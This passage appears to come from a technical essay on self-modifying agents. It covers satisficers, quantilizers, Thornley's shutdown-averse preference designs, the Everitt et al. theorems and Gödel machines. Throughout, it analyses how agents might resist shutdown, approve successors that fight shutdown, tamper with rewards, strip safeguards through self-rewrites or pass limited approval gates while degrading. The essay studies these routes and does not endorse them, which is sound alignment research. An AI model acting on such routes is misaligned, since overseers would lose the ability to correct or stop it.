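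In 2017, Armstrong described an agent that generally would not turn itself into a maximiser of its own utility function. His doubly bounded satisficer has a floor and a ceiling, and it accepts only policies whose expected utility lies between them. It has a reason to refuse a patch that would make it a maximiser, because the maximiser might exceed the ceiling. Armstrong says the design has no direct use, but it shows that a choice rule can give an agent grounds to reject the patch, whereas an ordinary satisficer's rule only allows the agent to accept it.

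The agent's behaviour depends on where the two bounds lie. Suppose it will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and can take either one as its utility. Picking at random gives an average of 1/2, and always picking the larger gives 2/3. If the bounds lie just either side of 1/2, the agent can pick at random. If they lie just either side of 2/3, it has to pick the larger number almost every time, as a maximiser would. With other bounds, it may follow an odd policy, such as picking the larger number when both exceed 1/2 and picking at random otherwise. That policy averages 1/4 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 25/48 (Armstrong gives 19/48, apparently by a slip), and no natural utility function corresponds to it.

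The ceiling is also easy to get around, because it applies only to expected utility. Suppose a maximiser would achieve a utility of 1 and doing nothing would achieve 0. An agent with bounds either side of 1/2 can't build the maximiser outright, but it can toss a coin, build the maximiser on heads and do nothing on tails, which has an expected utility of exactly 1/2. Armstrong also notes that when nothing is uncertain, the agent could become a maximiser of a different function that equals 1 when the original utility is within the bounds and 0 otherwise. He is therefore right to claim only that the design does not turn into a maximiser "directly".

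### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how strongly an agent selects for high utility. Taylor proposed it in 2015 as a safer alternative to a maximiser. It needs a base distribution, which assigns a probability to every available action. A designer might take this distribution from records of what people do in the same job. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and shortlists them from the top until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks from the shortlist at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q gets smaller it comes closer to maximising.

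No real system could calculate the expected utility of every possible action, but a system could approximate the quantilizer rule by drawing, say, 1,000 actions from the base distribution and picking one of the best 100 at random.

Random choice from a shortlist limits the harm that the agent can be expected to do. Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Cutting the list down to a fraction q makes the surviving actions at most 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

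Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designer doesn't have to know what the harms are or put them into the utility function. It is enough that people who act as the base distribution describes seldom do much harm.

To put numbers on Taylor's stock-market example, suppose the base distribution covers 1,000 equally likely trading plans, which would earn $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $1,000,000. The most profitable plan would also crash the market and do $1 billion of harm, which the agent's utility function does not include.

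| q | Plans on the shortlist | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $500,500 | 0.1% | $1 million |
| 0.1 | 100 | $950,500 | 1% | $10 million |
| 0.01 | 10 | $995,500 | 10% | $100 million |
| 0.001 | 1 | $1,000,000 | 100% | $1 billion |

With q at 0.1, the agent earns about 95% of what a maximiser would earn and has a 1% chance of crashing the market. The expected harm equals the bound in every row because the harmful plan ranks highest.

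A quantilizer may be able to build a maximiser. If Armstrong's inequality is right, that action will rank very high, and nothing in the quantilizer's rule excludes it. But the bound limits how often the agent will take it. If people in the base distribution would build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 will do so at most one time in 10,000. The agent keeps its choice rule mainly because the people it imitates seldom build maximisers, not because it protects the rule.

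If someone offers the agent a patch directly, this protection may disappear. Suppose accepting has the higher expected utility, and people faced with the same offer would accept half the time. With q at 0.1, acceptance fills the whole shortlist, so the agent is certain to accept. If people would accept only 1% of the time, acceptance makes up a tenth of the shortlist, so the agent has a 10% chance of accepting. Over ten such offers, it has about a 65% chance of accepting at least one.

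Repeated choices weaken the bound in a similar way. If the harms of separate choices add up, the total is still at most 1/q times the base distribution's total for the same series of situations. But some harms require a combination of steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, each with a base probability of 1%. People would take all three one time in a million. If each step ranks highest when it comes up, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 takes each with a probability of 10% and all three one time in a thousand, which makes the disaster (1/q)³, or 1,000, times as likely.

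A designer can avoid this by having the agent rank complete plans and choose only once, which keeps the factor at 10. But a single one-in-ten selection may be too weak for a long task. If the chosen plan builds a successor that also quantilises, the two rounds of selection can still multiply the probability of a harmful result by 100.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley proposes agents that depart from expected utility by lacking preferences between trajectories of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A over B, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. He does not claim that AI systems have preferences in a fuller sense.

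An example in his 2025 paper shows how this could stop a misaligned agent from resisting shutdown. People want to shut down an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it lets them, it has a 90% chance of a short life with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of a long life with 3. Resisting uses up one paperclip, and gives it a 10% chance of a short life with 0 and a 90% chance of a long life with 2. An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist, because it would expect 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from allowing shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options one lifespan at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short life and 3 instead of 2 in a long one, so it allows shutdown.

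The result also depends on the assumption that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley compares the agent to a customer whose free ice cream flavour is decided by spinning a wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel. He thinks any competent agent would behave this way, and that resisting shutdown nearly always uses up something the agent could have put toward its goals.

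### The argument that agents would complete their preferences

John Wentworth once held that incomplete preferences were harmless to the agents that have them, but he changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such an agent has an incentive to fill the gaps in its preferences. They wrote the post partly in response to Thornley's use of incomplete preferences for the shutdown problem. They model the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a change.

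In their example, John and David share a pizza. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. They switch pizzas only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John would veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

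The disadvantage of the vetoes becomes clear when we consider all the offers together. Suppose the pair have a 50% chance of starting with mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 50% chance of starting with anchovy and being offered pepperoni. Before they know which situation they will be in, they could adopt any of four policies.

| Policy | Possible results, equally likely | David's expected utility | John's expected utility | Ranking that the policy fits |
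|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 | None that puts pepperoni above mushroom |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy either way | 3 | 1 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| Accept both offers | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |

John and David use their vetoes to refuse both offers, though each would do better if they accepted both. They therefore have a reason to sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on anchovy and David gives up his on pepperoni. The contract leaves them with a complete ranking of the three toppings.

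This simple contract doesn't always suit both of them. Suppose they start with anchovy 80% of the time. If both give up their vetoes, David's expected utility falls from 2.6 to 2.2, because he loses anchovy more often than he gains it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by leaving part of the contract to chance. If David gives up his veto with a probability of only 25%, they still get anchovy 80% of the time, and the other 20% changes from mushroom to pepperoni. David's expected utility rises from 2.6 to 2.8 and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

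Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Such an agent can get B instead of A some of the time, without changing how often it gets C, by filling in its missing preferences at random with the right probabilities. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, and that an agent which keeps improving its commitments will become a utility maximiser. Thornley's agent fits this pattern because it prefers Y+ (eleven paperclips, late shutdown) to Y (ten, also late) but has no preference between either of them and X (five, early shutdown). If it completed its preferences by ranking Y+ above X, it would have a reason to avoid early shutdown.

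Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses of the argument and do not claim full rigour. John and David are oddly short-sighted, since they look ahead when they sign the contract but never accept a worse pizza now in the hope of trading it for a better one later. They also need to agree about which offers are likely. Otherwise there may be no contract both find attractive, though they might be able to use bets or insurance instead.

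### Planning ahead instead

An agent may be able to avoid these losses without completing its preferences if it plans ahead. Sami Petersen set out a choice rule for this in 2023. Roughly, the agent considers whole plans and rejects any plan whose result it likes less than that of another available plan. Petersen says that an agent following the rule could not have done better given its knowledge and values. Such results use decision trees (branching diagrams of choices), which Wentworth doubts are a good general model of an agent's environment. Petersen replies that he assumed nothing about how large or complicated the trees are.

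Thornley gives a similar answer, using what philosophers call resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The agent in his proposal might meet these two pairs of trades:

- It has Y+. Someone offers to exchange that for X, and then to exchange X for Y. If it tosses a coin each time, it has a one-in-four chance of ending with Y, one paperclip worse off than when it started.
- It has Y. Someone offers to exchange that for X, and then to exchange X for Y+. If it refuses any exchange it doesn't positively prefer, it stays with Y and never gets the extra paperclip.

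A planning agent sees that either pair of trades can end in X, Y or Y+. It rules out Y because it prefers Y+, and it has no preference between the other two. If it trades Y+ for X, it then follows its plan and refuses to trade X for Y. It has lost nothing, and it still has no preference between X and Y+.

Some philosophers object that this agent refuses Y only because it used to have Y+, and that it is irrational for present choices to depend on the past in this way. Thornley replies that a designer needs to know only whether such an agent is possible, and it clearly is. But the gap in the preferences now depends on the choice rule. If the agent stopped planning or sticking to its plans, the gap would again make it lose paperclips, and Wentworth and Lorell's incentive to fill it would return.

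Planning doesn't entirely answer Wentworth and Lorell's argument either. In the pizza example, it rules out only the policy of refusing both offers. Each of the other policies fits a complete ranking of the toppings, so the pair would appear to have complete preferences. But nothing determines which ranking they will act on, and they could pick a policy at random. Wentworth and Lorell are right that a sensible agent will often act as if its preferences were complete, but their argument doesn't show that the agent must adopt one ranking permanently.

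### Whether the agent would lose anything by filling the gap

Thornley's agent would lose nothing by gaining a preference between X and Y if it knew it would face only that choice, but uncertainty about its lifespan gives it a reason to refuse. Suppose someone offers the paperclip maker in Thornley's shutdown example a patch that would make it maximise expected paperclips. The patched successor would resist shutdown, and resisting would mean making one fewer paperclip. The present agent expects 1 paperclip in a short life and 3 in a long one if it stays as it is, compared with 0 and 2 if it accepts, so it refuses the patch for the same reason that it doesn't resist shutdown itself. It doesn't have to value its missing preferences to do this, since it objects only to the lost paperclips. If the successor could resist shutdown without losing any, the present agent would have no objection.

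Thornley argues in the 2025 paper that a capable agent will never give any lifespan a probability of zero, because no later evidence could raise that probability. All its real options are therefore gambles over the same set of lifespans, and he proves that, given some further conditions, its preferences among such gambles are complete. The gaps in its preferences affect what it learns in training, but it would not encounter them once deployed. If he is right, Wentworth and Lorell's incentive would have little effect after training, because the agent already has a complete ranking of its real options, which ignores how likely each lifespan is.

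That ranking can still lead it to build something that resists shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, a money-making agent has earned $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. On heads, it will earn nothing more and have a long life. On tails, it has an 80% chance of early shutdown, and if it escapes it will earn another $3. The average over its long lives is (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50. Before the toss, it could build a robot that would fight the shutdown after tails and reduce the chance of early shutdown to 20%. The average would then be (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 = $3.33, because a larger share of its long lives would earn $5. A short life is worth $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot even though it is not trying to live longer.

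The agent is therefore not reflectively stable, since it would approve a successor that resists shutdown. Thornley expects the problem to be small in practice, because building the robot would cost something, and an agent that gives short and long lives equal weight will refuse to pay more than about 42 cents for it. He also expects the agent to choose the cheapest method, which will probably be one that people can see. He thinks an agent that wants more ordinary helpers will usually copy itself, since copying is easy and a copy keeps the same preferences. To make a helper without those preferences, it would probably have to train one, and would then face the difficulties Salib describes.

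*Revisiting the shutdown problem* criticises the agent's reasoning more directly, comparing it to a bad argument for not paying taxes: either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. An agent that compares its options one lifespan at a time similarly ignores its power to live longer. Suppose an agent collecting coins in a small grid world can press a button to get three extra steps and reach a more valuable coin. Thornley's agent presses the button only some of the time, however much that coin is worth, so the loss has no upper limit.

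Thornley answers a similar example by arguing that the taxpayer and the agent want different things. The taxpayer would rather be free and poorer than in jail and richer, so ignoring the probability of jail is a mistake by the taxpayer's own standards. Thornley's agent has no preference between a long life and a short one, so by its own standards it loses nothing when it leaves the button alone. A developer who counts coins would still see a loss, so the pressure to remove this departure from expected utility may come from people rather than from the agent.

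## Theorems about agents that can rewrite themselves

So far, we have taken one design at a time and worked out how an agent would respond to a chance to rewrite itself. A theorem can cover a whole class of agents if we can define the class precisely. Everitt and colleagues formalised Omohundro's argument that agents preserve their goals and proved three such theorems. They found that the argument works only for an agent that predicts how a rewrite will change its behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function.

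### Actions that choose the next policy

In the standard model, an agent and its environment take turns. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. The history is the list of actions and percepts so far. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each possible next percept, and its utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent values a future at

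(score now) + γ × (next score) + γ² × (the score after that) + …

This total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

Everitt and colleagues model each action as a pair. In one version, the action at step t is (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁), where ǎₜ is what the agent does in the world and πₜ₊₁ is the policy it will follow at the next step. In the other, the action is (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁), where uₜ₊₁ is the utility function the agent picks for the next step. An agent that always picks its current utility function never modifies itself.

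The model deliberately exaggerates what agents can do by letting them rewrite themselves in any way at any step. It also covers accidental changes, such as when a Mars rover changes its future policy by running into a rock and damaging its computer.

The paper assumes "modification-independence", meaning that the agent's belief and utility function do not depend on the rewrites themselves. Two histories with the same percepts and the same actions in the world have the same utility, whatever policies the agent adopted along the way.

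### Three ways to value a rewrite

One of the paper's examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets utility for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it values the future.

Write h′ for the history after the agent's next action and percept, and V(h′, π) for the value of continuing from there with policy π. E stands for the expected value under the agent's belief. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to value an action:

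- Hedonistic: E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)]. The agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- Ignorant: E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, π)]. The agent uses its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on following its present policy whatever rewrite it makes.
- Realistic: E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ₊₁)]. The agent uses its present utility function and predicts that it will follow the policy it installs.

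Suppose the chess agent plays one game per step, wins 80% of its games and has γ = 0.9. If it replaced its utility function, it would play carelessly from the next game on and win only 10%.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 |

The realistic agent gets 0.8 from the present game and expects 0.9 × 1 from all the later ones, so it leaves the bug alone.

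Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic row. Let π′ be the policy that always installs the utility function that returns 1. Then for every policy π and history h, the hedonistic values satisfy

V(h, π) ≤ V(h, π′).

The proof is that no score can be higher than 1, so no total can be higher than 1/(1 − γ), and π′ reaches that total. In the worst case, the agent's only goal is then to survive and keep receiving perfect scores, which could make the agent hard to stop.

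Theorem 15 is about ignorant agents. If π and π̃ differ only in which successor they install after history h, their ignorant values are equal:

V(h, π) = V(h, π̃).

The agent expects to act the same way whether or not it rewrites itself, and neither its belief nor its utility function depends on the rewrite. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself and may install a terrible policy by accident.

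Theorem 16 is the positive result. Suppose an agent's initial policy π₁ maximises realistic value under its initial utility function u₁. Write Q(h, a) for the realistic value of taking action a after history h, judged by u₁. Then for every later step t and every sequence of percepts,

Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h)),

where h is the history that the agent's own actions and those percepts produce. Whatever the agent has turned itself into by step t, it does as well by u₁ as the original policy would have done.

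The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor that would do worse than π₁ after some percept. The successor can't do better than π₁ after any other percept, because π₁ is optimal after those too. Every percept has a positive probability, so installing the successor has a lower expected value than keeping π₁, and an exact maximiser won't do it. The next policy is therefore also optimal.

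### What Theorem 16 protects

A departure in the utility function is safe under Theorem 16. Agent A, whose utility stops rising at 50 units, fits the model once we scale its utility to lie between 0 and 1. It can rewrite itself freely and will still do as well as possible, as measured by the capped function.

But the theorem assumes an exact maximiser, so it does not cover satisficers or quantilizers. It also does not cover Thornley's agent, because no single utility function represents its preferences. These agents therefore lack the theorem's guarantee, but this does not imply that they would lose their departures from expected utility.

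Modification-independence rules out another way to protect a departure, because the utility function can reward the agent for what happens in the world but not for remaining cautious. A designer could drop the assumption and penalise every rewrite. Everitt and colleagues consider this unnecessary and point out that some rewrites are useful, such as those that save computing time without changing behaviour. It may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those rewrites.

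Even when both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees equal expected utility, not identical behaviour. In an earlier result from Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the agent keeps exactly its current policy, but Hibbard assumes that it rewrites itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues let their agent break ties in any way, so it could lose a safeguard that works as a tie-breaker, such as a rule to choose the more cautious of two equally good plans. The agent's successors may also behave badly in situations that the agent's own actions never lead to.

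The requirement that every percept has a positive probability also matters. Suppose a designer makes an agent certain that nobody will ever press its off switch. A successor that behaves terribly if someone does press it then has the same expected utility as one that behaves well, so the agent might install either. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, argue that Theorem 16 holds only with probability one, not for every sequence of percepts. That would be true of this agent, but both papers assume that no percept has a probability of zero, so the theorem seems correct as originally stated.

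The theorem settles less about departures in inference, because neither version of the model lets an agent rewrite its beliefs. Hibbard explains that an agent can judge a new utility function by predicting what would happen if it adopted that function. It can't judge a more accurate prediction model this way, because it would have to make the prediction with the old model. Instead, it has to compare the new model with its record of what happened, as Agent B did when it stopped rounding.

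An exact maximiser also has little reason to improve itself, since it already makes the best decision its beliefs allow. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a related difficulty about reflective AIXI, a theoretical agent whose unlimited computing power makes it unclear how recursive self-improvement fits into the model. A real system that could gain from rewriting its reasoning is not yet the kind of agent that Theorem 16 describes.

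The theorem also does not prevent a realistic agent from tampering with its percepts. The chess agent would not change its utility function, but it might hack the chess program so that it reports victories. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), later work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna identifies designs that remove the incentive to tamper with rewards, including one that optimises the current reward function.

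### Exploration and value learning

Everitt and colleagues mention that realistic agents may remove exploration, a designed departure from expected utility. An agent that always takes the action it thinks best can get stuck with a wrong picture of the world, because it never tries the actions that would correct it. Designers therefore make some agents explore, for example by choosing a random action on a small fraction of steps. Such exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

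For example, suppose one machine always pays 0.6 per step. A second machine pays either 1 at every step or nothing at all, and the agent gives it a 1% chance of being the good kind. With γ at 0.9, staying with the first machine is worth 0.6/0.1 = 6. Trying the second machine once, and going back if it pays nothing, is worth

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (0 + 0.9 × 6) ≈ 5.45.

If the designer has added an instruction to try every machine once, the agent expects to gain about 0.55 by deleting it first. But if the second machine is actually good, an agent that deletes the instruction gets 6 instead of 10. The designer added the instruction in case the agent's beliefs were wrong, but the agent uses those same beliefs to decide that the instruction is useless.

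An agent that gave the second machine a 20% chance would value trying it at 6.32 and would try it without being told to. Exploration that the agent itself estimates to be worthwhile is part of maximising expected utility, so the agent has no reason to remove it. Only exploration beyond that amount departs from expected utility.

The paper makes this point in a remark, not a theorem, because an agent that explores at random isn't an exact maximiser. But the exploring agent is a clearer case of removal than Agent C, whose rule permitted a patch without favouring it. The exploring agent maximises whenever it isn't exploring, so on those steps it favours the patch. A departure in the choice rule seems most likely to disappear when the rest of the rule still maximises.

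The paper makes a similar point about value learning, in which an agent learns what to value. If learning replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, just as it will resist designers who try to correct that function. Suppose an assistant currently values serving coffee, and tomorrow people will tell it whether they want coffee or tea, with equal probability. If their answer overwrites its utility function, it will serve coffee half the time, which is worth 0.5 by its current values. If it stops learning today, it will always serve coffee, which is worth 1.

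A designer can avoid this by having the agent revise its beliefs instead of its utility function. Hibbard discusses a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which an agent averages many possible utility functions, weighting each by its probability given the history. He points out that this average is itself a single utility function that never changes. An assistant with the fixed goal of serving whatever people want expects a utility of 1 if it listens and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to keep learning. Learning changes its belief about what people want, and the new belief is an improvement by its own fixed standard.

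### Agents that fall slightly short of maximising

Theorem 16 would be more reassuring if an agent that nearly maximised was nearly as safe. Tětek and colleagues show that this depends on what is imperfect about the agent. They use the same model and consider four imperfections:

- Imperfect optimisation: the agent may choose an action whose value is up to ε below the best available.
- An inaccurate utility function: the agent's score for any step may differ from the correct score by up to ε.
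- Inaccurate beliefs: the probability that the agent assigns to any set of next percepts may be wrong by up to ε.
- Impatience: the agent's discount factor γ is lower than the correct factor γ*.

For the first three, the largest possible losses are

- imperfect optimisation: min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) at step t
- inaccurate utility function: 2ε/(1 − γ)
- inaccurate beliefs: 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

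Each loss is the future utility, counted from a given step, that the agent gives up compared with acting optimally. The bound for imperfect optimisation is an average over what the agent might have observed by that step. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the losses are as follows.

| Step | Imperfect optimisation | Inaccurate utility function | Inaccurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
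| 30 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 67 and later | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

We can't use the table to rank the imperfections, because ε measures something different in each column. For imperfect optimisation, an ε of 0.01 is an error in the total value of the agent's future, equal to a thousandth of the maximum. For an inaccurate utility function, it is an error in the score of a single step, which can recur at every step. For inaccurate beliefs, it is an error of one percentage point of probability. We can still compare how the losses change over time, and only the loss from imperfect optimisation grows.

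The loss the agent tolerates grows with t because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1. The agent tolerates a loss of up to ε at step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. At each step, it can take a good action worth 1 or a bad action worth 0. With the numbers above, it could plan to take the good action for 66 steps and the bad one from then on. At step 1, this plan falls short of the best option by 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the agent's tolerance of 0.01. The agent carries out the plan by installing a new successor at every step, each one step closer to the change. By step 2 the shortfall is 0.0106, so an agent that had to stay within 0.01 of the best option at every step would have to abandon the plan. An agent that can rewrite itself can hand over to a successor that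 doesn't have to meet this standard.

Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. The bound reaches its ceiling of 100 at step 918 when γ is 0.99, and its ceiling of 2 at step 9 when γ is 0.5.

Because the bound is an average, things can go wrong much sooner in unlikely circumstances. In a case adapted from the paper, some percept has a probability of 0.001. A successor that gets no further utility after that percept loses at most 9, so the expected loss is at most 0.001 × 9 = 0.009. The agent could install that successor immediately. The first rewrite could therefore remove a safeguard that matters only in rare situations, such as a response to a shutdown request.

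Agents with the other three imperfections maximise exactly, but with slightly wrong information. By Theorem 16, their successors act optimally on the same wrong information, and nothing in the model corrects it, so the loss stays constant.

A constant loss can still be large when an agent is too impatient. If γ is 0.9, the worst-case loss is about 0.84 out of a possible 11.1 when the correct discount factor is 0.91, and about 87 out of 100 when it is 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.9 values seven perfect steps followed by nothing at 5.2, and seven worthless steps followed by perfect ones forever at 4.8, so it chooses the seven perfect steps. With the correct factor of 0.99, those two futures are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

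### Whether the bounds apply to designed departures

Tětek and colleagues studied errors, not deliberate design, but their definition of imperfect optimisation doesn't depend on why an agent falls short. A satisficer that accepts any option within 0.01 of the best fits the definition exactly, so the same worst case applies. Its tolerance allows it to choose an inferior successor as well as to make less effort. This result is consistent with Armstrong's complaint that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined, and it also implies that the range of possible behaviour can widen over time.

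With a larger tolerance, the bound soon becomes uninformative. If the designer lets an agent give up 5% of the maximum, or 0.5 in the example, the bound reaches its ceiling at step 30 and allows any behaviour after that.

In other ways, the bounds don't carry over to designed departures, because they measure loss by a utility function that the paper treats as correct, or nearly so. A designer who builds a quantilizer is willing to lose some utility to avoid harms that the utility function leaves out. For that designer, a large loss in the table might be either a disaster or the intended restraint.

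The bounds also describe only the worst case. For knowledge errors, the likely loss may not be far below it. If the errors in the utility function are random, the expected loss in one of the paper's examples is 0.05, a quarter of the worst case. Tětek and colleagues give no such figure for imperfect optimisation. They don't investigate whether the agent would keep or remove its tolerance, and they leave open whether an agent that knew about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to rewrite itself.

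### Rewriting on proof of benefit

An agent could avoid drifting by refusing any rewrite that it can't prove to be an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a system of this kind. It begins with a problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function u. It can rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that

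u(if it makes this rewrite now) > u(if it does not).

If the machine doesn't make the rewrite, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already includes any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, provided its axioms are consistent. Because u also counts the future rewrites that the present one leads to, he thinks later changes can't undo the benefit.

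The machine can change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old one. This matches the simple thesis closely. If a designer puts a satisficing rule or a random exploration rule in the initial problem solver, the machine will replace it, like any other inefficiency, once it can prove that something else is better. It can also add exploration when it can prove that an experiment is worthwhile. It may even delete its proof searcher in an environment where the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever.

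Schmidhuber allows the function u to measure worst-case performance instead of an expected value, which would be a departure from expected utility. The machine would judge every rewrite by its worst case, including a rewrite that replaced this standard with expected utility. This would make the departure much safer from removal than one in the problem solver, although the machine could still give it up if doing so improved the worst case.

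Schmidhuber also describes a version that replaces ">" with "≥", so that the machine makes any rewrite that provably does not lower u. This raises the same problem with ties as Theorem 16. A safeguard that makes no difference to u would survive under ">" unless removing it saved computing time that u counts, but under "≥" the machine could remove it without any gain in u.

A departure can also survive because the machine can't find the proof it needs. Schmidhuber accepts that some useful rewrites have no proof, and that a machine with limited time will miss others. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses another limit, the Löbian obstacle. A consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness, which is the property that everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons in such a system therefore can't fully certify a successor that will rely on the same kind of proof.

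### Later work on approving rewrites

Most systems that modify themselves rely on an automatic check instead of a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls this check a gate and assumes that it always finishes by accepting or rejecting a proposed successor. The paper proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, and the present program scores 0. Someone can write a successor that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, because it has accepted a program that is no improvement or rejected one that is. So no gate can judge every successor correctly, and a gate that uses randomness can't keep its chance of error to a third or less on every successor. The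 Gödel machine avoids the contradiction because it doesn't accept every real improvement.

A gate can do both jobs if it runs each candidate for a limited time and considers a limited number of them, but then it identifies only improvements on that limited test. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of successors in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. If each test lasted an hour, for example, a series of successors could weaken a safeguard that mattered only on the second day and still pass every test. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a similar limitation. It describes agents that keep a fixed language model but rewrite the prompts, tools and code around it, and its guarantees about reward apply to "ideal utility" only under an extra condition.

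*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) finds that an agent can stop meeting the statistical conditions for learning reliably even if it changes itself only when it can prove an immediate increase in its utility. That utility might depend on how well the agent fits the data it has, and a change that increases it can also widen the range of models the agent might adopt until those conditions no longer hold. A designer's limit on that range is like exploration, because its benefit comes from better learning later and the agent considers only the immediate loss of utility.

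The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the theorems of Everitt, Tětek and their colleagues as conditional on their assumptions. It warns that a constraint verified for one version of a system may fail once the system revises the part of itself that generates or evaluates changes.

Another approach is to give a system explicit goals about how its goals should change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes metagoals that lead a system towards a stable set of goals and others that let its goals keep changing at a moderate pace. The metagoals for stability rely on the Contraction Mapping Theorem. If each revision brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeated revision leads from every starting point to the same end point. A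 designed departure from expected utility in the system's original goals would therefore last only if the end point also contained it.

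## Why behaviour alone cannot show whether a departure is a value or an error

Theorem 16 protects whatever an agent's utility function rewards, but we can apply it only if we know that function. With a real system we would have to infer the function, and the system's behaviour will fit more than one. An agent that always lets people shut it down might value obedience, or it might want to keep running and be very bad at getting what it wants. The two behave alike until something improves their reasoning, after which only the first still lets people shut it down.

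### A utility function for any behaviour

Everitt and colleagues observed that any policy is optimal for a utility function u that assigns 1 to following that policy and 0 to departing from it. Agent C in the 50-unit example takes the first acceptable option on its list. If C's utility function u assigns 1 to stopping there and 0 to doing anything else, then stopping there is the only thing C values, even though it looks like a shortcut in C's choice rule.

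The paper limits the claim to agents that can't modify themselves. Suppose C accepts a patch and becomes a maximiser. From then on it scores 0 whenever it departs from its old policy, so accepting the patch was a mistake by the standard of u. An observer could still describe C as a perfect maximiser by adding a reward for accepting the patch. Modification-independence excludes such rewards, but C's behaviour doesn't show whether C satisfies that assumption.

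Everitt and colleagues also note that a change to an agent's utility function can produce any change in its future policy. One observer could therefore describe the patch as a repair to C's choice rule and another as a replacement of C's values, and both would predict the same actions afterwards.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studies the same problem when the agent may be irrational. It considers inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system watches what people do and infers a reward function that represents what they want. Most such systems assume that people choose optimally, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer both the reward function and the planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy and contains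 all of the person's rationality and bias.

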